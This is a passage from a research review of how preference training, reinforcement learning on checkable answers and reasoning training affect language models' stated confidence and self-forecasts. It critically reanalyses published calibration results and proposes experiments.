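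These results show that, after RLHF, a model's stated confidence can be a better guide to whether its answer is correct than agreement among ten samples. Tian and colleagues didn't ask the base models to state their confidence, so the results don't show whether RLHF improved it.

The case for stated confidence looks weaker in light of later work, especially for smaller models. Leng and colleagues' models were very overconfident before and after PPO, and Shen's small models stated high confidence regardless of their accuracy. Even when stated confidence has a low ECE, it can have much less resolution than consensus among answers, as in the earlier comparison of signals.

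### The missing test of in-advance forecasts

The evidence that preference training makes forecasts worse is strongest for forecasts based on token probabilities or on agreement among a model's answers. Instruction tuning seems to harm agreement-based forecasts less, though direct evidence separating the two stages comes from only one model lineage. Stated confidence is often too high before preference training, and it rises further when training rewards models for stating high numbers.

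Almost none of this evidence concerns forecasts made before answering. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on base models, and the tests of forecasts in released models have no matching tests of the same models before preference training. Leng and colleagues asked models for their confidence after an answer, and Tian and colleagues asked for it either with the answer or afterwards.

A model's forecasts of its own success can be well calibrated even if its repeated answers agree more often than they are right. Suppose that, after preference training, a model gives the same answer to each of ten questions in 98% of its attempts, and that seven of those answers are right. Agreement, used as a measure of confidence, is overconfident by 28 points. The model's chance of success is 98% on the seven questions and at most 2% on the other three. A forecast of 70% on every question would be almost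 perfectly calibrated, but far too low for those seven and far too high for the other three. To do better, the model would need to distinguish the three questions it usually gets wrong from the rest. If its answers had varied more before preference training, its chances of success would have been less extreme, and the same 70% might have been a reasonable forecast for many of the questions.

Researchers could run the missing test on a model such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. They would ask each version for a forecast in the same format, include solved examples so that the base model could follow the format, and score each version's forecasts against its own repeated attempts.

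## Before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Several research groups have trained small open models with RLVR and compared their confidence before and after. ECE usually fell on the kind of task used in training, mainly because accuracy rose, while stated confidence tended to move even closer to 100%. The results conflict on whether confidence became better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. All the studies measured confidence after the model had answered, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

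### What one training step does

These studies mostly use GRPO or a close variant, with 8 responses to each question in the experiments by Ma and colleagues and 32 in those by Damani and colleagues. GRPO converts each response's reward $r_i$, which is 1 or 0, into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one $-0.58$. The update makes every token in the correct responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, and the updated model moves on to new questions.

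This training loop doesn't include a request for a confidence estimate, and giving one wouldn't affect the model's reward. Researchers usually add that request later, when they test the model.

GRPO behaves differently when the answer is itself a probability, such as the chance that an experiment will succeed. Bereket and Leskovec report in their 2025 paper *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO induces overconfidence when outcomes are partly random. Dividing by $\sigma$ can cause this on its own. Suppose the true chance is 70%, the model's guesses cluster around 90%, and the reward is minus the squared error. A success favours the higher guesses slightly, because 90% was nearly right. A failure favours the lower guesses strongly. Without the division, the average push on a guess of $q$ when the true chance is $p$ is proportional to

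$$p \cdot 2(1-q) - (1-p) \cdot 2q = 2(p - q),$$

which is negative here and reaches zero at $q = p$. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes the two pushes equally strong, because the rewards in a group are also more spread out after a failure. The average push becomes $p - (1-p) = 0.4$, which stays positive however high the guesses go, so training drives them towards 100%.

This can't explain overconfidence after ordinary RLVR on mathematics or trivia, where the reward doesn't score probabilities. Damani and colleagues also left out the division by $\sigma$, and their trained models still ended up with nearly 100% confidence in every answer.

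### Near-certainty on every answer

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Test | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before RLVR | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
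| Six other tests | Before RLVR | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other tests | After RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

On HotpotQA, ECE fell by 0.16 to 0.37, and the trained model had a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same three scores. Its ECE and Brier score would both be 1 minus its accuracy, or $1 - 0.63 = 0.37$, and its AUROC would be 0.50 because its confidence would never vary.

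Before training, average confidence on HotpotQA was at most 93%, the sum of accuracy and ECE, so training raised confidence by at least about 7 points. Accuracy rose by 23 points, which made the model less overconfident even though its confidence no longer carried any information. On the other six tests, accuracy hardly changed, so it did not offset the rise in confidence.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | 1 minus accuracy after |
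|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13.5% | 12.4% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8% | 62.2% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.378 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 39.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.605 |
| MATH-500 | 46.8% | 38.6% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.614 |
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 80.1% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.199 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6% | 90.8% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.092 |

The last two columns agree on every test. The base model's confidence was already high everywhere. Its ECE on CommonsenseQA was zero because its average confidence, about 89%, happened to match its accuracy. On SimpleQA its confidence was nearly as high or higher, but it was right 13.5% of the time. RLVR removed the little variation that remained.

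The comparison is flawed, though, because the two models were asked for their confidence in different ways. The base model wrote its answer and confidence in a single response. For the trained model, Damani and colleagues took the finished response, added a sentence stating that thinking time had ended, and had the model complete it with a number from 0 to 100. When they prompted the trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its ECE on the six other tests was 0.39 instead of 0.46, slightly below the base model's 0.40. The change of prompt affected ECE on those tests as much as the training did, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.46 is weak evidence that RLVR itself did harm. On HotpotQA, the same change of prompt lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

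Other training runs by Damani and colleagues gave similar results. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, its accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and its ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.56 to 0.47. On five tests outside mathematics, its ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.49 even though its accuracy also rose. They also trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct on HotpotQA. Its accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 16.4% to 61.7% and its ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38, but its ECE on the other tests stayed at 0.48.

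### Rising token probabilities

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode on mathematics problems for about 120 steps and tracked its confidence on AIME24, the 2024 exams from an American mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

This number was probably calculated from token probabilities rather than written by the model, because the calibration errors that Ma and colleagues report alongside the rise match the token-probability rows of their results. Their formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which can't produce 0.98 for a long solution, since even 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.999 each have a product of 0.37. The figures look more like an average per token, which measures how predictable the wording is. RLVR makes rewarded wordings more likely, so we would expect this average to rise whether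 or not the model's judgement of its answers changed.

The test is also small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the rise in accuracy from 27.5% to 42.5% amounts to between four and five problems, although Ma and colleagues sampled eight responses to each one.

The paper's main evidence of worse calibration is the rise in one-sided error from 0.312 to 0.362. Its text links these figures to AIME24, but its results table lists them as averages over five mathematics tests. On AIME24, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505 for token probabilities and fell from 0.550 to 0.510 for stated confidence.

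The reported averages suggest that overconfidence fell. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence on AIME24 gives an overconfidence of about 0.605 before training ($0.88 - 0.275$) and between 0.555 and 0.575 after it, because confidence rose by 10 to 12 points while accuracy rose by 15. These values are higher than the ECEs in the table, 0.461 and 0.370, which is impossible if they describe the same responses. The rise in token probabilities is credible, but the experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence grew.

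### Four studies of one model

Qwen3-8B appears in four studies, which makes it the best case for comparing results. Each study started from the released, already post-trained model and measured its stated confidence before and after RLVR. Average confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE.

| Study and test | Accuracy | ECE | Upper limit on mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
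| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 95% → 99% | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Ma and colleagues, five maths tests | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 90% → 95% | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, eight maths tests | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 94% → 96% | 0.719 → 0.732 |
| Seven maths tests, three training runs | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 91% → 91% | 0.644 → 0.775 |

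The last row comes from *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). They found that plain GRPO improved both ECE and AUROC, although their introduction says that models trained with RLVR are systematically overconfident. The fall in ECE closely matches the rise in accuracy, so average confidence probably stayed near 91% while accuracy caught up with it.

The rise in AUROC is harder to explain by accuracy. Fan and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each test before averaging, so the rise can't come from pooling easy tests with hard ones, though a change in the spread of difficulty within each test could account for part of it. The standard deviation across the three training runs was 0.06, so a study with a single run could overstate the effect or miss much of it.

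The difference in prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues asked the model to solve the problem, point out specific steps that could be wrong, and then state its confidence. Ma and colleagues asked for a number immediately after the answer. Pointing out possible errors can't be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues also asked for this before training, when AUROC was only 0.644.

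If the GRPO runs also trained with this prompt, the update could have changed the length of the analysis. The version of GRPO that Fan and colleagues describe averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a shorter response has more weight in the update. This favours short analyses when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong, because a longer response spreads the penalty over more tokens. If the model tends to state lower confidence after a long list of doubts, training would improve AUROC without rewarding accurate confidence numbers. Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

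High starting confidence limits how much RLVR can harm these models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B each stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one in twenty responses, even before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence also started high, so the difference between a base model and a post-trained one is smaller for stated confidence than for token probabilities.

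### Beyond the training subject

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that RLVR on mathematics lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 45.4% to 43.9% on eight tests of factual knowledge, reading and general reasoning. ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515, and AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.642. About a third of the rise in ECE came from the lower accuracy, and the rest from higher confidence.

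Fan and colleagues found improvement instead when they tested mathematics-trained models on programming and programming-trained models on mathematics.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | None | 45.5% | 0.418 | 0.690 |
| Programming | RLVR on mathematics | 49.5% | 0.315 | 0.721 |
| Programming | RLVR on programming | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| Mathematics | None | 43.9% | 0.472 | 0.644 |
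| Mathematics | RLVR on programming | 56.4% | 0.335 | 0.734 |
| Mathematics | RLVR on mathematics | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 |

Changes in accuracy help explain these results. Training on either mathematics or programming made the model better at the other, which brought its accuracy closer to its high confidence. It didn't make the model better at recalling facts or reading passages, so any rise in confidence there increased the error. On programming tests, stated confidence also seems to have fallen, since its upper limit went from 87% to 81% after training on mathematics and to 76% after training on programming. Higher accuracy was therefore only part of the improvement on those tests.

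### Larger models

Most before-and-after tests use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment at two smaller sizes, with one training run each. The 8-billion-parameter figures below come from the run that used the same random seed as the smaller models.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 26.8% → 46.0% | 0.531 → 0.391 | 0.691 → 0.782 |
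| 4B | 42.5% → 66.0% | 0.468 → 0.221 | 0.641 → 0.813 |
| 8B | 44.0% → 71.7% | 0.474 → 0.174 | 0.640 → 0.820 |

The smallest model had the highest AUROC before RLVR and the lowest afterwards, because the larger models gained about twice as much. If more runs showed the same pattern, it would mean that model size affects self-assessment differently before and after RLVR. The evidence is only suggestive, because there was one run per size and the standard deviation between runs at 8 billion parameters was 0.06.

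Ma and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the ECE of Qwen3-14B, the largest model in these comparisons, on all five of their mathematics tests. Its average ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.22 as accuracy rose from 54% to 64%, so the upper limit on its average confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE, rose by 3 points. They don't report AUROC for this model.

### Confidence that the written number misses

After RLVR, other measures of confidence often rank answers better than the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues averaged the token probabilities within the final answer of the model they had trained on HotpotQA. This measure had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence, but its calibration was no better, with an ECE of 0.36. In the model trained on mathematics, token probabilities did little better than chance on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.52.

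A model that writes "0.9" also gives some probability to "0.8" and "0.7", so Fan and colleagues averaged over all the digits the model might have written. This raised AUROC from 0.644 to 0.765 before training, and from 0.775 to 0.864 after GRPO on mathematics. RLVR therefore still improved the ranking by about 0.1 with this averaging, and the improvement isn't just a change in which round numbers the model prefers.

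A model that states 100% confidence in every answer can therefore still have a usable signal about which answers are correct. An AUROC of 0.50 for its stated confidence doesn't prove that RLVR erased that signal, though most users still see only the stated confidence.

### Declining to answer after reasoning training

If RLVR makes models more certain, we would expect them to abstain less. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests this. According to Damani and colleagues' summary of the results, language models struggle to abstain when they should, and further training for reasoning often makes this worse.

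As in the delegation tests, a model's willingness to answer is separate from its ability to rank questions, so a count of refusals needs a confidence measure alongside it. Damani and colleagues measured confidence on questions that a model should often decline, using a variant of HotpotQA on which they had also trained the model. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions were missing one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third were missing both. A model could sometimes answer from memory, but its confidence should have been lower when evidence was missing. On 500 new questions of this kind, RLVR raised accuracy from 30.4% to 46.0%, while AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.50. The model had learned to answer questions with missing evidence without stating any doubt.

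In one published example, the question was the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and both useful paragraphs had been removed. The base model wrote that it had no direct information, guessed Italian and gave 80% confidence. After RLVR, the model stated in a single sentence that he was American. The correct answer was Lithuanian-born French. The base model's confidence was much too high, but its reasoning at least showed that the answer was a guess.

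### A direct test of forecasts

None of these studies asked a model to estimate its chance of success before it attempted a question. Their results could carry over to forecasts if RLVR raises every probability a model states about itself. They might not, because a model making a forecast can't draw on its finished reasoning, which may look equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong.

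A direct test would take copies of a model saved throughout RLVR, called checkpoints, and apply the design suggested for preference training. Researchers would turn thinking off and set a short output limit to keep the model from solving the question in its response before forecasting. The questions should include subjects outside the training data, and the experiment should cover several training runs.

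Changes in forecasts on individual questions would be the most informative result. Suppose training raises the success rate on one question from 10% to 80% and leaves another at 10%. Forecasts that track the model's ability should rise for the first question but not the second. If both rise from 60% to 75%, training has only made the model more confident in general, even though its average forecast may be closer to its average success rate.

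Olmo 3's RL-Zero version would suit such a test, since RLVR is its only post-training. The leading commercial models are harder to study because their developers train them on many kinds of task at once, rarely publish their full training methods, and don't usually release the version from just before reinforcement learning. Results from 8-billion-parameter models trained on a single subject may not apply to these commercial models.

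## Reasoning models against their non-reasoning counterparts

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same networks and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. But if RLVR pushes stated confidence towards 100%, we would expect reasoning models to judge their own answers worse than ordinary chat models do. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* supports that expectation, reporting that RLVR produces extremely overconfident models.

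The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. The first paper examines the probabilities of the tokens that state the model's decision. After a long trace, these tokens only repeat a decision already made in the trace, so their probabilities contain no information about confidence. Yoon and colleagues measured the confidence models stated after answering. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Damani and colleagues also measured stated confidence and found it close to 100% on every answer after RLVR.

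### Six reasoning models from four backbones

In their main experiments, Yoon and colleagues used models with about 32 billion parameters. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5 Instruct, GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5. They also compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off.

Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and the other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Every model was prompted to work step by step to an answer, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten phrases to express it, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The non-reasoning models therefore also wrote out some working, but more briefly and directly.

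The factual questions are the most informative, because long reasoning does little to improve accuracy on them.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
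| OR1-Preview (reasoning) | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 | 47.0% | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all four reasoning models in the table were less accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts, yet they had lower ECEs and higher AUROCs. The clearest case is GLM-Z1, whose accuracy was 7 points below GLM-4's, but whose ECE was 0.037 lower and AUROC 0.078 higher. The upper limit on its average confidence was 78%, against 89% for GLM-4. Higher accuracy can't explain these improvements, although it could explain much of the fall in calibration error after RLVR.

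The GLM models also had the same accuracy, 40.2%, on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. GLM-Z1, the reasoning model, did better than GLM-4 on both ECE (0.327 against 0.460) and AUROC (0.572 against 0.516). It was still very overconfident, though, and not much better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The reasoning models' forecasts were poor in absolute terms on NonambigQA too. GLM-Z1's Brier score was 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.245 it would have scored by giving its own accuracy, 57%, as its forecast for every question. R1-Distill-Qwen and OR1-Preview did better than constant forecasts of their own accuracy, but only by 0.009 and 0.002.

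The count of 33 appears to rest on the Brier score and AUROC. If we also require a lower ECE, R1-Distill-Qwen fails on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, where its ECE was 0.105 against 0.094 for Qwen2.5 Instruct. The May 2025 version of the paper also lists identical main results for QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode on every dataset. Two different models are very unlikely to match to three decimal places throughout, so six of the 36 comparisons are in doubt.

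Yoon and colleagues report three exceptions, in which the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC, and attribute them to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, the model chose the closest option and stated 85%. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage because the options themselves reveal some of the errors. The difference in confidence does help separate right answers from wrong ones, but it would disappear if the same questions had no options.

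### How much depends on the way of asking

The advantage in ECE depended on the response format. When the models had to write a bare probability such as 0.95 instead of choosing a phrase, GLM-Z1's ECE on NonambigQA rose to 0.306, while GLM-4's fell to 0.217. Of the four pairs tested this way, only EXAONE-Deep had a lower ECE than its counterpart on that dataset. The advantage in AUROC depended much less on the format. All four reasoning models had a higher AUROC than their counterparts on both factual datasets, by 0.05 to 0.15.

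In a different check, however, R1-Distill-Qwen lost its lead in AUROC. Every model in the main experiments always wrote its most probable next token, but here R1-Distill-Qwen sampled its tokens at random, as its developer recommends. It scored 0.767 against 0.769 for Qwen2.5 Instruct on TriviaQA and 0.716 against 0.720 on NonambigQA, though its ECE was still lower. The researchers ran this check on only one reasoning model.

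The Qwen3 test is the most useful of the extra tests because it compares the same weights with thinking on and off. The models chose a confidence phrase without seeing the numerical range attached to it. On NonambigQA, accuracy was almost the same, at 51.6% with thinking and 51.0% without, but thinking lowered ECE from 0.370 to 0.246 and raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.710. Since the weights are identical, the difference must come from what the model writes before it states its confidence.

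### Separating reasoning from reinforcement learning

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't necessarily test the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen by training a Qwen2.5 base model on examples written by its larger model R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. The Chinese developer Skywork then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming to R1-Distill-Qwen to make OR1-Preview. Yoon and colleagues tested both models, so their results allow a comparison before and after this reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over the six datasets, calculated from their results.

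| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 54.7% | 0.235 | 0.679 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 60.7% | 0.124 | 0.707 |
| OR1-Preview | 62.8% | 0.110 | 0.716 |

R1-Distill-Qwen, which had no reinforcement learning at this size, had about half the ECE of Qwen2.5 Instruct. Further reinforcement learning changed little. AUROC rose on four datasets and fell on the two mathematical ones. These results show that learning to write long traces can improve stated confidence, and that further reinforcement learning needn't undo the improvement. They are compatible with the evidence that RLVR can harm stated confidence in smaller models.

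### What happens to confidence during a trace

Yoon and colleagues credit the improvement to what they call slow thinking, which includes considering alternatives, checking an answer and going back on earlier steps. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen had to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. The researchers cut the reasoning trace at each token and made the model give its answer and confidence immediately. The model always answered Cleisthenes, which is correct, but its confidence rose after it wrote that Cleisthenes created the council, fell when it turned to Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

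To test whether such movements improve confidence in general, they cut every trace on the two factual datasets at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. Accuracy stayed fairly stable wherever they cut. For reasoning models, ECE, Brier score and AUROC generally improved as the trace got longer, and most of these trends were statistically significant. Non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best at 0%, before they had written any of the trace.

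The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked for its answer and confidence again.

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
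| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing explicit reasoning about confidence had little effect. Removing alternatives and backtracking raised ECE much more, to about the level with no trace at all, though AUROC fell less. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point with these edits, so the model was judging nearly the same mix of right and wrong answers.

This is good evidence that the model's stated confidence depends on the contents of the trace, but weaker evidence that it depends on backtracking in particular. GPT-4.1 edited the traces, with instructions to keep only the parts that supported the final answer. In a published example about the Order of the Elephant, the original trace considered Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and contained several expressions of uncertainty. The shortened version mentioned only Denmark and contained no expressions of doubt. The edit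 had removed the alternatives, the hedging and most of the length, and any of these changes could have affected confidence.

Removing only the hedges made the model more overconfident but raised its AUROC. Yoon and colleagues found that on TriviaQA the model then stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time, and they attribute the higher AUROC to the use of two levels. But tied answers count as half in the AUROC, so having fewer levels does not in itself raise it. The split between the two levels must have followed correctness more closely. Perhaps GPT-4.1's own knowledge affected how firmly it reworded right and wrong claims.

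Non-reasoning models also improved, without further training, when the prompt contained three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow thinking. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. Its new ECE was lower than GLM-Z1's 0.209, and the two models' AUROCs were nearly the same.

This experiment does not fully isolate slow thinking as the source of the gains, although the published abstract states that it does. The starting figures come from a version of the test in which the ordinary models gave their answer in one turn and their confidence in the next, and most of them did worse this way than in the original single-turn test. Compared with the single-turn results, Qwen2.5 Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA fell slightly, from 0.720 to 0.696, while GLM-4 and EXAONE-3.5 still improved. The experiment also lacks a control in which the three examples show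 ordinary, direct reasoning, so some of the gain may come from having examples at all.

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) examines whether a model can state its uncertainty directly or needs to explore possible answers first. It notes that measures based on many sampled answers also use extra computation to explore what the model might say. A long reasoning trace can do some similar exploration within one response. If the trace moves between Cleisthenes and Pericles before settling on one, it contains some of the information that repeated sampling would give, and the model can use that information when stating its confidence.

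Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that R1-Distill-Qwen could report little lasting self-knowledge without a reasoning trace. Without one, its AUROC was 0.689 on TriviaQA and 0.618 on NonambigQA, compared with 0.769 and 0.720 for Qwen2.5 Instruct after ordinary working. Reasoning training seems to have taught the model to write out useful evidence about its answer, which it then had to read back. A forecast made before any work could not draw on that evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to R1-Distill-Qwen because its training always included a trace.

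Larger models may gain more from their reasoning traces. Yoon and colleagues found that on NonambigQA, the relative improvement in Brier score between an ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart grew with model size. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that AUROC rose more in larger Qwen3 models after RLVR. Both findings concern confidence after answering, so neither shows that larger reasoning models are better at forecasting their own success.

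### More reasoning and confident mistakes

Yoon and colleagues found that extending a finished reasoning trace did not reliably improve calibration. They added the word "Wait," to the end of the trace so that the model would continue, and concluded that the quality of the reasoning mattered more than its length.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini to answer five sets of questions and state their confidence in each answer. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. When the researchers compared low, medium and high amounts of reasoning, they found that more reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong.

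A model's average confidence in its wrong answers can rise even if it never becomes more confident in any individual mistake. Suppose a model with little time to reason gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. On 30 of these, which it could solve with more work, it states 60% confidence. On the other 20, where it holds a firm misconception, it states 90%. Its average confidence in wrong answers is 72%. With more reasoning, it corrects the 30, and the average for the remaining wrong answers is 90%. The model now makes fewer mistakes, and its overall calibration may well have improved.

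This selection effect could explain part of the result on wrong answers, but not the greater overconfidence that Mei and colleagues also report across all questions. Separating the selection effect from greater overconfidence would require comparing the model's confidence at all three amounts of reasoning on the questions it got wrong every time.

Mei and colleagues' study also has no non-reasoning counterparts, so it doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' main comparison. A reasoning model can be overconfident and still be less overconfident than the ordinary model built on the same network. Mei and colleagues compare their results with the very low ECE of GPT-4's base model, but that figure came from token probabilities for given options, which measure something different from stated confidence.

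Mei and colleagues also tested whether models become better calibrated when they review their own reasoning traces. The review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from rough biographical dates, with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When told to identify flaws in its reasoning, it lowered its confidence to 20%.

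Asking a model to find flaws may lower its confidence in all its answers, which would reduce the calibration error of any overconfident model. The study's main measures are expected calibration error (ECE) and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin. Neither shows whether confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones.

### A model that commits too early

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism for overconfidence after long reasoning. Each token that a model writes depends on the tokens before it. If the first few lines of a trace favour a wrong answer, later lines may keep supporting it, and the growing consistency may raise the model's confidence. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions on which the first idea is wrong, and $\text{conf}(B)$ the average confidence after $B$ tokens of reasoning.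 If the model never changes its mind, its accuracy stays at $1 - \varepsilon$, and

$$\text{overconfidence}(B) = \text{conf}(B) - (1 - \varepsilon).$$

If a model's first idea is wrong on 30% of questions, raising its confidence from 80% to 95% would increase its overconfidence from 10 to 25 percentage points.

Their experiment doesn't support this account. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions on topics such as counting, logic and spatial relations, with four instructions that ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. They asked for the model's confidence after each answer. With direct answers, the model was right 46% of the time and overconfident by 49 points. With the most reasoning, it was right 74% of the time and overconfident by 24.5 points, half as much. Average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. The model must often have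 changed its answer, which the formula assumes never happens.

Hiremath and Hiremath base their claim of a drift on expected calibration error (ECE), which they report as 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a little, and 0.015 with the most. These values can't be right, because ECE cannot be smaller than overconfidence, and the smallest overconfidence they report for this model is 0.245. Accuracy did fall from 73% to 65% between the second and third amounts of reasoning, but each had only about 40 to 50 usable responses, so a drop of that size could easily be chance.

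The study has other weaknesses as a test of reasoning models. Llama 3.1 8B is an ordinary chat model that followed instructions to write out more or fewer reasoning steps. Only 42% of responses contained a scorable answer and confidence, and a model may be less likely to give a clear number when it is unsure. The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B only without reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model benefits more from a reasoning trace.

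### Forecasts during long coding tasks

Question-answering studies measure confidence in a finished answer. Barkan and colleagues came closer to forecasts in an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent solves by reading code, editing files and running commands. After every tool call, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed within its limit of 70 calls. They also asked for a final estimate after it submitted its solution. The first forecast came after one action, so it wasn't strictly in advance, but most of the work was still to come.

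Barkan and colleagues ran 499 tasks with ten configurations, five using OpenAI models and five using Claude models. Four used reasoning: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with up to 4,096 tokens of hidden reasoning. The researchers expected these four to do better, because training for reasoning might encourage models to notice errors and change course. But they did about as well as the others or worse, both in overconfidence and in AUROC.

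Every model was overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. An ideal forecaster's average would not drift like this. If $h_s$ is everything the model has seen up to step $s$, then over a fixed set of tasks

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(c=1 \mid h_s)\bigr] = P(c=1) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

New information should raise the forecast on some tasks and lower it on others, leaving the average unchanged. If the average starts too high and then rises, the model is giving too much weight to encouraging signs or too little to discouraging ones.

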